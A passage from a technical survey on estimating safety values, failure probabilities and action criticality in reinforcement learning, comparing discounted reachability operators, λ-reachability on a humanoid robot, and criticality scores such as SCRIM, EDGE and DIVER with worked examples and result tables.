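The length of the warning also depends on how negative the margin becomes once failure has happened, which ought not to matter. At $\gamma = 0.99$, if the last state's margin is −0.1 instead of −2, the sign is wrong 10 or more steps before failure. If the margin is −20, the sign is wrong only at 303 steps or more. Giving failures a large negative margin therefore produces earlier warnings, but the network then has to fit a steeper drop at the edge of the failure set.

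### Operators that change the discount

Several groups proposed new forms of the equation in 2026. Chen and colleagues replace the one-step update with a look along a whole stretch of a recorded rollout. Their method, λ-reachability, picks a random number of steps $n$, with probability $\lambda$ of continuing at each step, and takes the lowest margin seen over those steps. With probability $\delta^n$ it also includes the network's own estimate for the state it has reached, and otherwise it leaves that estimate out. In the sign convention used here, the equation is

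$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{g(s_t), \dots, g(s_{t+n-1}),\ b\}\big]$$

where $b$ is either $V(s_{t+n})$ or a number too high to affect the minimum. The average look ahead is $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, so 100 at $\lambda = 0.99$. This version evaluates the policy that produced the rollouts. It doesn't look for the best one.

With $\lambda = 0$ the method looks one step ahead and the equation becomes the 2019 one, with $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$. The advantage appears as $\lambda$ rises. In the older equation, moving $\gamma$ towards 1 makes the answer more accurate but weakens the contraction. Here the contraction factor is the average of $\delta^n$, which equals

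$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\delta}{1-\lambda\delta}$$

Chen and colleagues set $\lambda = \delta = 0.99$, which gives a contraction factor of about 0.5, so each exact update at least halves the largest error. Raising $\lambda$ further makes the answer more accurate and strengthens the contraction, but the method needs more data because it relies on long uninterrupted rollouts.

It only delays the wrong sign in the corridor. At those settings, the value turns positive at 228 steps instead of 110. With $\lambda = 0.999$, it would turn positive at about 1,200 steps if the rollouts were long enough.

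El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, take a different route. They multiply each future margin by the discount before taking the minimum. For a system that moves in steps, this amounts to

$$V(s) = \min\{g(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s')\}$$

The value $k$ steps before the end of the corridor is $-2\gamma^k$, which has the right sign at any distance because it is negative for every $k$. The table compares the exact solutions with the discount $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both set to 0.99.

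| Steps before failure | True value | 2019 equation | λ-reachability | Reachability-preserving operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | −1.71 | −1.98 | −1.81 |
| 50 | −2 | −0.82 | −1.72 | −1.21 |
| 100 | −2 | −0.10 | −1.20 | −0.73 |
| 200 | −2 | +0.60 | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| 300 | −2 | +0.85 | +0.41 | −0.10 |
| 500 | −2 | +0.98 | +0.88 | −0.01 |
| never fails | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

As the bottom row shows, the reachability-preserving operator gives every state that can stay safe forever a value of exactly 0, whether its clearance is a millimetre or a kilometre. This happens because the operator multiplies positive margins by ever smaller numbers, which shrinks them towards zero. It still separates safe states from those that cannot avoid failure, but it no longer measures how safe the safe states are. El-Hajj and colleagues also derive a version with a fixed time limit, in which safe states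 keep a positive but reduced value.

The sign of a number close to zero is also hard to estimate reliably. If a network's errors reach 0.05, the designer needs a threshold of −0.05 to avoid classifying safe states as doomed, and the network is then guaranteed to detect only failures up to 298 steps away. This range is still longer than the 2019 equation's, but it depends on the network's accuracy.

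*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* learns the task return and the safety value together, and caps the return at the safety value so that an action can't score well if it leads somewhere unsafe. Its safety value still follows the 2019 equation, and the paper claims to recover the true safe set only as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the corridor, it would make the same error at 110 steps.

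The trained policies had almost no violations in 11 simulated environments where an adversary disturbed the robot. The highest average cost was 0.03 per episode, in a hopping task. The proof that the method finds the best safe policy requires the designer to scale up the margin. The required factor grows as the discount approaches 1 and as the smallest margin left by any safe policy shrinks towards zero. The paper acknowledges that large factors can make training unstable, that users have to tune them by hand, and that the strict guarantee no longer holds with neural networks.

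### How λ-reachability did on a humanoid robot

Chen and colleagues tested their method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They first trained a walking policy, then recorded simulated rollouts that began with a random event pushing the robot towards failure. Three tasks covered flat ground, rough ground and thrown balls. The comparison method used the 2019 equation, with $\gamma$ rising from 0.9 to 0.99.

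One measure was the share of the time before a failure during which the network was giving a warning. Another was the share of states leading to failure that it classified as safe.

| Task | Warning time, λ-reachability | Warning time, 2019 equation | False-safe rate, λ-reachability | False-safe rate, 2019 equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 99.98% | 22% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 98% | 22% | 6% | 60% |
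| Thrown balls, simulated | 99% | 23% | 6% | 60% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 81% | 62% | 20% | 45% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 74% | 14% | 31% | 72% |

Some of the large gap in simulation may reflect how quickly each method learns, and longer training might have narrowed it. A one-step update passes information about a failure back only one step at a time, and Chen and colleagues trained for just 2,000 steps. With $\lambda$ set to 0, their method did about as badly as the older one, so the gain comes from looking further along the rollout.

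Neither measure penalises false alarms. A monitor that warned all the time would score 100% on warning time and 0% on false-safe errors. Chen and colleagues guard against this by also reporting errors in the value itself and plotting how accurately the network classified safety during training.

A simpler method trains the network to directly predict the lowest margin that followed each state in complete rollouts. It did slightly better on both measures in every simulated task. Chen and colleagues treat it as an impractical ideal because rollouts on real robots are often cut short, and their labels may then miss a later failure. But testers with a simulator usually have complete rollouts, and if they only want to know whether the present policy will fail, direct prediction is the obvious method to try first. They can't use it to find out whether a better policy could avoid the failure.

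The method did worse on the real robot than in simulation. The network misclassified about a fifth of the states leading to failure as safe on flat ground, and almost a third when people threw balls. Shorter lookaheads did slightly better on flat ground, where $\lambda = 0.5$ gave a false-safe rate of 19%. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because long lookaheads rely on a predictable future, which noisy body sensors don't provide, whereas a camera system tracked the balls along smooth paths.

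### Simulating an escape instead of learning a value

Engineers who know the dynamics can avoid the discount. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) choose a backup policy and a small set of states that they can prove safe, such as hovering near a fixed point. They simulate the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time $T$. The current state counts as safe if the simulated path avoids failure and ends in the proven set. The state's value is the smaller of the lowest margin along the path and the margin inside the proven set at the end.

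Only the small set needs a proof. The backup policy can be an unverified neural network, because each simulation checks what the policy would do from that state. The resulting policies stayed safe in every test on a lane-keeping task and on an aerobatic task with a ten-dimensional quadrotor model. The guarantee covers only the known, deterministic dynamics, so a gust of wind that the model leaves out could still cause a crash.

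This method errs towards false alarms. Suppose the car's backup policy brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the proven set consists of stationary cars. If the car is 30 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, it hits the wall in the simulation, so the state counts as unsafe, although harder braking would stop the car in time. The time limit can also cause false alarms. The car takes 4 seconds to stop under the backup policy, so with $T = 3$ it would count as unsafe even 200 metres from the wall. Yun and colleagues therefore train the backup policy to reach the proven set quickly from as many states as possible.

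### Learning a failure probability instead

A critic can also estimate how likely failure is. For a given policy, the probability $p(s)$ of ever failing is 1 inside the failure set. Elsewhere it equals the average probability over the possible next states:

$$p(s) = \mathbb{E}[p(s')]$$

To find the lowest probability that any policy can achieve, the designer takes the minimum over actions of the same average.

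This recursion has the same weakness as the safety Bellman equation. For the parked car it becomes $p = p$, which any number satisfies. The usual solution is again a discount, $p(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[p(s')]$ outside the failure set, and it again makes distant failures look less serious. A certain failure $k$ steps away gets the value $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain failure 100 steps away gets 0.37, and an alarm with a threshold of 0.1 does not go off until failure is 229 steps away.

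The discounted number also combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0.37 can mean a certain failure in 100 steps or a 37% chance of an almost immediate one. The number is the probability that failure would occur before the episode ended if each step had a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending it at random. The output of a critic trained this way should not be called a "probability of failure" without that explanation.

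A fixed time limit removes the bias. Let $p_h(s)$ be the probability of failing within the next $h$ steps. It is 1 inside the failure set, and elsewhere

$$p_h(s) = \mathbb{E}[p_{h-1}(s')], \qquad p_0(s) = 0$$

The recursion stops after $h$ steps, so it needs no discount. The network needs the number of remaining steps as an extra input, and its estimate does not cover failures after those $h$ steps.

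Estimating a failure probability requires only a yes-or-no label for each state, while estimating a safety value requires a numerical margin. Yes-or-no labels suit harms that a person can recognise but not measure. When failures are rare, though, almost every label is "no", so estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within about 20% takes around 25,000 rollouts. A margin provides information on every rollout because it is lower for a near miss than for a comfortable pass.

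The safety value has a more serious problem in systems with randomness, where averaging can hide rare failures. The simplest version replaces the next state's value with its average, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* does. Suppose one action leads to a safety value of +1 with probability 99% and −2, a failure, with probability 1%, for an average of 0.97. Another always leads to +0.5. A critic trained on averages rates the first action higher, even though only that action can fail. Ranking by failure probability correctly favors the second.

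Planning for the worst case also ranks the actions correctly, because it scores the first action at −2. But if the noise has no upper limit, some sequence of disturbances can make any policy fail, so failure counts as unavoidable from every state. The designer therefore has to choose a maximum disturbance size to guard against, and the result holds only for disturbances up to that size.

A safety value is more informative than a failure probability when the machine has little randomness and its margin is measured in physical units. For a car on a dry road, for example, the safety value gives the remaining margin in metres. A failure probability with a stated time limit is better when chance decides the outcome, or when the only available label is "failed" or "did not fail".

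### How accurate learned values are

Researchers can check a learned value against an exact solution only on small systems. El-Hajj and colleagues used two, a point mass that the controller pushes along a line and a constant-speed car that it can only steer. They trained small networks using the known dynamics and compared them with numerical Hamilton-Jacobi solutions. For the point mass, the plots show small differences between the learned and numerical values. For the car, the learned boundary between safe states and those where failure is unavoidable lines up well with the exact one.

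This is encouraging, but the failures tested are not very distant. With the published speed, steering limit and obstacle size, a car in the doomed set hits the obstacle within about a second, or roughly ten of the method's steps. The results don't show whether a network could detect a failure hundreds of steps away, where the exact value is nearly zero. El-Hajj and colleagues also leave open whether their training procedure is guaranteed to converge when a network replaces the exact function.

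A simple bound shows how small errors can grow. If each round of training fits its targets to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, and each exact update shrinks errors by a factor $\rho$, the final error is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

The bound is 100 times the fitting error with the 2019 equation at $\gamma = 0.99$, and about twice the fitting error with λ-reachability at the settings in the table. The actual error is usually smaller than the bound. But training reduces the average squared error, so it doesn't guarantee a close fit in every state. The fit is most likely to be poor in rare states near the edge of the failure set.

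For large systems, researchers compare the network's predictions with what happened in recorded rollouts. In the flat-ground simulation, λ-reachability had a mean squared error of 0.09, or a typical error of about 0.3, compared with about 1 for the 2019 equation. The displays in the same paper mark any state within 0.5 of the limit as a near violation, so an error of 0.3 is a large part of that band. These figures measure how well each network predicted one policy's behaviour, and don't show whether a better policy could have saved the robot.

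### When the state is an image

With camera images, both the margin and the state are uncertain. In one environment that Tabbara and colleagues studied, a simulated humanoid must put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. The simulator reports only whether contact occurred, so they trained a classifier on image features and used its output as the margin. The sign of this output separates failures from other states, but its size has no physical unit, so a safety value computed from it can't be read as a distance or a probability.

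A single image may also leave out information that affects the outcome, such as speed. A photograph of the car 30 metres from the wall looks the same at 20 and at 25 metres per second, but the car can stop in time only at the lower speed. A network given only that frame has to assign both cases the same value. Earlier frames or the robot's own sensor readings supply some of the missing information. Tabbara and colleagues use both in the model that predicts how image features will change, except for one simulated car whose position and heading are visible from above.

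One study compared five image encoders, networks already trained on large collections of pictures or video, in four simulated environments. It judged each critic by how well it worked in a safety filter, which switches to a safe controller when the critic's value falls too low. Continuing to train the encoder along with the critic substantially improved collision avoidance. An encoder trained only for the task could match or beat a general one that stayed fixed. One plausible reason is that features that help recognise objects need not preserve the small differences in distance that decide whether a collision is avoidable.

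Retraining the encoder changes the features that the prediction model depends on, so the system can no longer use that model to look one step ahead and has to rely on the critic's rating of the proposed action. Tabbara and colleagues found that looking ahead probably works better when the encoder suits the prediction model, and that the critic's direct rating is preferable otherwise.

Random errors in an image-based margin tend to lower the estimated safety value, because that value depends on the lowest reading along the path. Suppose the true margin is constant and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 100 readings is then about 0.25 below the truth on average, so a target built from a long rollout makes safe states look more dangerous than they are. Discounting has the opposite effect, but the two errors don't reliably cancel, because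 the first depends on how noisy the images are and the second on how far away the failure is.

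## Measuring how much a wrong action would cost

A positive safety value means that at least one action still avoids failure, but it doesn't show how many do. Measures of criticality distinguish states where almost any action is harmless from states where every action except one leads to failure, usually by comparing the $Q$ values of the available actions. Here $Q$ means expected return, not the lowest margin ahead.

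### The definitions

In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, criticality is proportional to the variance of $Q^*$ across the possible actions, where $Q^*$ is the expected return if the agent plays perfectly afterwards:

$$\text{Var}_a[Q^*(s,a)] = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \big(Q^*(s,a) - \bar{Q}^*(s)\big)^2$$

$|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{Q}^*$ is their average value. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the optimal policy from the definition because they wanted human trainers to supply the scores, and trainers often don't know that policy. Their definition accepts any score from 0 to 1 that rises with the variability of expected return between actions.

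Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, reached the variance by another route. They start with how unpredictable the return $G$ is from a state, then subtract the unpredictability that remains once the action is known:

$$\text{Var}[G \mid s] - \mathbb{E}_a\big[\text{Var}[G \mid s,a]\big] = \text{Var}_a[Q^\pi(s,a)]$$

If a coin toss decides the game whatever the agent does, the return varies a lot, but knowing the action removes none of that variation, so the score is zero. Karino and colleagues give every action equal weight and call a state critical if it scores in the top tenth. They tested this on a maze of 121 cells, with a column of cliffs down the middle broken by a single gap. The score was highest in the gap, where a step up or down ends the episode.

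Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical when the best action is worth much more than the average one:

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a) > t$$

The left side is the return an agent loses if a random action replaces the best one, and $t$ is a threshold. They also tried a version without $Q$ values, which counts a state as critical when the policy strongly prefers a few actions. It was less reliable. They had trained their policies to act as randomly as the task allows, and such a policy can appear more random by exploiting details like the clipping of out-of-range actions. A policy trained only for return may instead be nearly certain of its action everywhere, which would make every state look critical.

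Another common score is the gap between the best and worst action, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017 as a difference in the policy's action probabilities. Grushin and colleagues use the difference in $Q$ values where the agent has them and the difference in log-probabilities where it doesn't. The logarithm matters. If the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$ for some constant $T$, then

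$$\log \pi(a_{\text{best}} \mid s) - \log \pi(a_{\text{worst}} \mid s) = \frac{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{worst}}}{T}$$

so the log gap is proportional to the value gap. With two actions and $T = 1$, the raw probabilities differ by 0.987 when the value gap is 5 and by 0.9999 when it is 10, which makes the two cases look almost the same. Many policies don't tie probability to value in this way, though, and for them the log gap measures only how sure the policy is.

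All of these scores concern a single action. Grushin and colleagues define true criticality over $n$ consecutive actions:

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[G_t]$$

The perturbed policy $\pi'(t,n)$ takes $n$ random actions starting at time $t$, then returns to $\pi$. The resulting drop in expected reward is measured in units of reward, such as points in a game. For $n = 1$, the drop equals $V^\pi(s)$ minus the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over actions, which matches the score of Huang and colleagues if the policy picks the best action.

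The best $Q$ value minus the average differs from true criticality when the policy doesn't choose the best action. Suppose that in Pong the ball is at the paddle and only one of three moves is correct, so the $Q$ values are 0, −1 and −1. The best value minus the average is 0.67 whatever the policy does. True criticality is also 0.67 if the policy makes the correct move, but it is −0.33 if the policy makes a wrong one, because a random move would then be better on average.

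The last definition restricts the size of the mistake. Ciftci and colleagues call their score SCRIM, and it measures the most that a small error could cost:

$$C_\varepsilon(s) = Q^\pi(s, a_E) - \min_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} Q^\pi(s, a_E + \delta)$$

Here $a_E$ is the action in a human or expert demonstration, $\delta$ is the error, and $\varepsilon$ limits the error in each component of the action.

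### Variance and expected loss can disagree

Grushin and colleagues compare two states with 21 actions each. In the first, the policy's action is worth 100 and the other twenty are worth −100. In the second, the values are evenly spaced from −100 to 100. The table adds a third state in which only one action is bad. The last column applies when the actions are steering angles in order and a small error moves the agent to a neighbouring angle.

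| Values of the 21 actions | Variance | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Worst loss from a small error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worth 100, twenty worth −100 | 1,814 | 190 | 200 | 200 |
| Evenly spaced from −100 to 100 | 3,667 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Twenty worth 100, one worth −100 | 1,814 | 9.5 | 200 | 200 if the bad angle is next to the chosen one, otherwise 0 |

In the first state, the average value is −90.5, so a random action loses about 190. (Grushin and colleagues give 200, which excludes the 1-in-21 chance that the random action is the one the policy would choose.) In the second state, the average is 0 and the loss is 100. By variance, the second state is twice as critical, although a random action there loses about half as much.

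Variance also gives the first and third states the same score, though the expected loss differs by a factor of 20. It ignores whether values are above or below the average, so one good action among bad ones counts the same as one bad action among good ones. Subtracting the worst action's value from the best action's value gives all three states the same score.

The third state resembles the car on a straight, empty road. Spielberg and Azaria note that the variance there may be low and suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. With this weighting, a position that allows a three-point shot becomes more critical for a professional basketball player than for a novice, who would probably miss anyway.

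However, the weighting can make all of a confident policy's states look unimportant, and the score is then a poor guide to what happens if a fault overrides the policy's choice. For the ball at the paddle, the plain variance is 0.22. If the policy makes the correct move 99% of the time, the weighted variance is 0.0099, about 22 times lower, although a wrong move would still lose the point.

### Estimating the loss with rollouts

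Computing true criticality exactly is usually impossible. An agent with six possible actions has about 2.8 trillion different sequences of 16 actions. Grushin and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the policy up to time $t$ and save the simulator's state.
2. Let the policy continue for $h$ steps and record the discounted reward.
3. Reload the saved state, take $n$ random actions, let the policy finish the remaining $h - n$ steps, and record the discounted reward again.
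4. Repeat the third step with fresh random actions, and average the results.
5. Subtract that average from the reward in the second step.

The horizon $h$ saves the simulator from running every trial to the end of the episode. If the expected difference in reward is the same at every step, the share of the total that lies beyond the horizon is

$$\frac{\sum_{k=h}^{\infty}\gamma^k}{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k} = \gamma^h$$

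To keep this share below 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$, $h$ must be at least $\ln 0.01 / \ln 0.99 = 458.2$, which rounds up to 459 steps. The minimum is 44 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 4,603 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a constant difference rarely holds when the concern is failure. A crash causes a large loss all at once. If it comes 500 steps after the mistake, a 459-step rollout misses the whole loss rather than the 1% expected under that assumption. Discounting limits the error, since a loss of 1,000 at that distance adds only 6.6 to the true value, but a tester who cares about the crash itself should run the episodes to the end.

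The number of trials depends on how much their results vary. After each trial, the program computes

$$\frac{t_\alpha\, \hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the losses so far, $N$ is the number of trials and $t_\alpha$ is a constant of about 2 for 95% confidence. It stops once this half-width of the confidence interval falls below a target. Grushin and colleagues used a target of 0.2 points and at least 10 trials. If random actions lose one point half the time, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and the rule needs about 27 trials. If the standard deviation is 2, it needs nearly 400.

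This rule can stop too early when disasters are rare. Suppose random actions cost 10 points in one trial out of 20 and nothing otherwise, so the true criticality is 0.5. The chance that the first 10 trials all show no loss is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. In that case the standard deviation is zero, so the confidence interval has no width. The program then stops and reports a criticality of 0, which is a false-safe error. Requiring at least 59 trials would reduce the chance of this error to below 5%.

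The method also needs a simulator that can return to the same state. If the simulator is deterministic but can't save its state mid-episode, the program can replay the episode from the start, which is slower. If the simulator is random but can save its state, the program must repeat the unperturbed run as well as the perturbed ones. If the simulator is random and can't save its state, this method can't estimate true criticality. The method can't be used directly on a patient or a car in traffic, so estimates for such systems depend on the simulator's accuracy.

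These estimates take a lot of computation, even for Atari games. Grushin and colleagues computed them for two games and two training algorithms, using 1,000 states for each combination and six values of $n$. This took about a week on an eight-core computer with one graphics card, or about 25 seconds per estimate on average, which is far too slow for an agent that acts several times a second.

### Which mistake to simulate

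Random actions are a crude model of how agents go wrong. They are mainly useful because they don't depend on the agent's own estimates of how good each action is, which may be wrong in exactly the states that matter. Their effects are also easy to average, and the expected loss of reward is easy to interpret.

An attacker would pick the worst action rather than a random one. Grushin and colleagues rejected using the worst action in their definition because the only convenient way to identify it is from the policy's ranking, which can be wrong. Suppose the true values of three actions are 0, −1 and −0.1, and the policy takes the first but wrongly ranks the third as worst. Simulating the third action gives a loss of 0.1, while a random action loses 0.37 on average and the true worst action loses 1.

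In robotics, random actions are a problem because they usually differ greatly from the intended action. If a robot has seven controls that each run from −1 to 1, a random command falls within 0.1 of a typical intended command on every control only about once in ten million draws. Ciftci and colleagues argue that a policy which copies demonstrations makes small errors, so a useful score should measure the effects small errors can have.

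The worst small error may be one the policy would never make. Ciftci and colleagues tested this on four simulated manipulation tasks by disturbing the robot at only 5% to 30% of its steps, depending on the task. The disturbances came from either a network trained to cause failure or random noise of the same maximum size.

| Disturbance | Drop in success, average of four tasks |
|---|---|
| Trained to cause failure, at the highest-scoring steps | 14.8 points |
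| Trained to cause failure, at random steps | 4.3 points |
| Random noise, at the highest-scoring steps | 1.0 point |

The first two rows show that SCRIM finds steps where a harmful push does more damage. The difference between these rows is about three times its standard error, with 100 episodes per task in each condition. But noise of the same size at the same steps had almost no effect, so an engineer who expects random jitter would consider a high score a false alarm.

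A policy's real errors are probably somewhere between worst-case errors, which are chosen to cause failure, and random errors, which are drawn afresh at each step. A policy that has learned to reach slightly too far left will do so every time it meets the same situation, and that bias may happen to be harmful. For a small set of discrete actions, such as the moves in Pong, replacing the policy's action with a random one seems good enough. For continuous controls, the error should have a maximum size, and it's worth measuring both the average and the worst loss within that limit.

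### How SCRIM compares with simpler scores

SCRIM estimates its score with a second network, called the adversary. During training, the original policy stays fixed and the adversary adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ to every action. The adversary receives a reward of −1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it learns to cause failure. A critic trained alongside the adversary estimates how the adversary's reward depends on the action. The score of a demonstrated state is the critic's value for the demonstrated action with the adversary's error added, minus its value for the demonstrated action alone.

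The critic learns its values while the adversary keeps interfering in later steps, so the score does not quite measure the harm from one isolated mistake. Ciftci and colleagues list this among the differences between their method and the ideal definition.

The SCRIM paper compares its measure with five alternatives: treating all states equally, distance to the object, how small the demonstrated movement is, variance of $Q$, and best minus average $Q$. In the hammer task, SCRIM peaked just before the grasp, while the two scores based on $Q$ peaked briefly during contact instead. The movement score spiked at every change of phase in the task, whether or not the change was critical.

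Reading a graph is weak evidence, so they also used each score to train new policies. Each policy learned to copy the demonstrations, with more weight on the higher-scoring states. The justification is a bound on how much worse the copying policy $\pi$ performs than the expert $\pi_E$:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon^2}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[C_\varepsilon(s)\,\|\pi(s) - \pi_E(s)\|^2\big] + \text{smaller terms}$$

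$J$ is the expected return, and the average is over the states the expert visits. Each copying error counts in proportion to the state's criticality. The proof assumes that value changes smoothly with the action, which is doubtful when a gripper either catches a handle or misses it.

The table gives success rates in percent over 100 attempts. The last column shows the average when the new policy was trained on only a quarter of the states. The program picked these states at random, with high-scoring states more likely to be picked.

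| Score used | Stack cube | Turn faucet | Insert peg | Hammer | Average | Average, 25% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all states equal | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 | 47.0 |
| Distance to object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Small movements | 41 | 21 | 5 | 69 | 34.0 | 29.5 |
| Variance of $Q$ | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 | 47.8 |
| Best minus average $Q$ | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 | 48.5 |
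| SCRIM | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 | 54.0 |

The gains over equal weighting on cube stacking and hammering are too large to be chance. The 8-point gain on the faucet could be chance, since two equally good policies can easily differ by that much over 100 attempts each. When Ciftci and colleagues doubled the error limit, success fell from 91% to 73% on cube stacking and from 47% to 37% on the faucet. The table uses the best settings they tried, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

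The exception is peg insertion, where SCRIM didn't help. With a quarter of the data, it reached a 13% success rate, half that of ordinary training on all the data. Ciftci and colleagues explain that the original policy was already accurate at the critical states, so there was nothing to correct by giving those states extra weight. A criticality score can therefore be correct without improving training, so success rates are an indirect test of whether the score is correct.

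The comparison with the two $Q$ scores may also be unfair. Both scores need accurate values across the whole range of actions, but Ciftci and colleagues trained the $Q$ network on rollouts of the frozen policy, which contain little information about actions the policy wouldn't take. SCRIM's critic learned from deliberately disturbed actions close to the policy's own. The result shows that SCRIM works better with the data each method had, but it doesn't show that variance or expected loss is the wrong quantity to estimate.

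On a real robot arm, SCRIM weighting raised success from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook, with 25 attempts each. Training the adversary took 50 and 150 real attempts on the two tasks, and many of these had to be allowed to fail. In simulation, it took 100,000 to a million steps.

A partly trained critic can produce scores that look normal but are meaningless. Ciftci and colleagues used networks saved halfway through training to choose which steps to disturb. This still worked well on the hammer task, but on the other three tasks the disturbances did no more damage than the final adversary did at random steps.

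### Proxies learned from data

An agent in operation needs a proxy, a score that is quick to compute and should rise and fall with true criticality. The $Q$ and probability gaps are such proxies, and several groups have developed others by training or sampling.

EDGE, which Guo, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from recorded episodes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a model that predicts an episode's final reward and marks the time steps that matter most. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which reuses the design, describes the first stages. One network compresses each state into a short list of numbers. A second, recurrent network reads these lists and the actions in order and keeps a running summary of the episode. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from the similarity between cases, then uses the recurrent network's output to predict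 the final reward. The steps that most influence this prediction get the highest scores.

A step can help predict a loss without having caused it. In Pong, the frame in which the ball has just passed the paddle predicts the lost point almost perfectly, so EDGE could give it a high score even though its true criticality is zero. Since EDGE scores completed episodes, it is more useful to an engineer reviewing them than to an operator who needs a warning.

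StateMask, from Cheng and colleagues in 2023, learns by intervening. As *RICE* (2024) explains, a network called the mask looks at each state and outputs 0 or 1. With 0 the agent acts normally, and with 1 a random action replaces its choice. Training minimises

$$|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar{\pi})|$$

where $\eta(\pi)$ is the agent's expected total reward and $\eta(\bar{\pi})$ is the same quantity with the mask in place. The mask learns where randomness does no harm, and the steps it leaves alone are the important ones. A mask that never intervened would satisfy this objective perfectly, so training also needs some pressure to intervene.

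This is closer to true criticality because it changes actions and observes the results. But it measures only the combined effect of all the interventions. If a random action loses 5 points at a dangerous step and another gains 5 at a step where the policy is making a mistake, the total is unchanged and the mask can mark both steps as unimportant.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, need neither a simulator nor extra training to score a state. They work with robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and can propose many different actions for the same situation. For each state they sample 32 proposals and record the policy's internal representation of each, a list of $d$ numbers. The score is the variance of each number across the proposals, averaged over the list:

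$$u_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \text{Var}_k\big[z_{t,j}^{(k)}\big]$$

where $z_{t,j}^{(k)}$ is the $j$-th number for proposal $k$. Proposals tend to agree while the arm moves through empty space and to differ just before a grasp.

To check the disagreement score, Park and colleagues restarted a kitchen simulator from each of 500 states, tried the sampled actions and estimated how often each action led to success. For each state, they then subtracted the average success rate from the best, which gives Huang and colleagues' score restricted to actions the policy itself proposed. This difference had a rank correlation of 0.49 with disagreement, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

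That correlation makes the score useful for training but weak as an alarm. If disagreement and true criticality were jointly normal with this correlation, the 10% of states with the most disagreement would include only about a third of the 10% that are truly most critical. Park and colleagues used the score to weight training examples for a second network that chooses between proposals. On the kitchen tasks, the weighting raised success from 50.6% to 54.7% with one policy and from 34.9% to 38.1% with another.

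Disagreement misses a state when the policy is confidently wrong. If all 32 proposals reach for the wrong side of a cup, they agree and the state looks routine. The check on 500 states misses this too, because when every proposal fails, the best is no better than the average and the reference score is also zero. The measure can also produce false alarms when the proposals differ but would all work, for example when some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

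### Testing the low scores as well

The usual way to test a proxy is to disturb the agent at the steps with the highest scores and measure how much reward it loses. Guo and colleagues tested EDGE this way by replacing the agent's actions at those steps with random ones. Studies of attacks on agents use a similar test, but disturb the agent's observations instead. Grushin and colleagues object that such tests penalise false alarms but tend to miss critical states with low scores.

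Suppose 100 of 1,000 states are critical. One proxy gives high scores to 20 states, all of them critical. Another gives high scores to 120 states, 90 of them critical. Among the high-scoring states alone, the first proxy is right 100% of the time and the second 75%. But the first misses 80 critical states and the second misses only 10, so the second is much better as an alarm.

Asking people doesn't solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues showed 72 participants sets of states that a Pong policy supposedly treated as critical, some with deliberate errors. People trusted the policy significantly less when it made a wrong move in one of the states shown, but their ratings didn't drop when a critical state was missing from the set. With about 12 people per condition, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect, but the result is plausible because an omission is harder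 to notice than a mistake.

To measure true criticality across the whole range of proxy scores, Grushin and colleagues took one state from each of 1,000 episodes. In half the episodes they chose the state at random, which mostly gives low scores because most moments in a game are uneventful. In the other half they chose the state whose score was furthest from any already in the sample, to include rare high scores. For one Pong agent, the results suggested that the proxy underestimated the criticality of states with middling scores.

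Finding rare critical states with low scores takes many samples. If 1% of low-scoring states are critical, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance.

The two measures can disagree without the proxy being wrong. True criticality is low when the policy is about to make a fatal mistake, but the proxy may still be high because the network has learned from similar situations in which the choice of action mattered. Grushin and colleagues point out that this would count as a false alarm in the comparison, although an operator would want a warning at that moment.

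## Converting criticality into a number of tolerable mistakes

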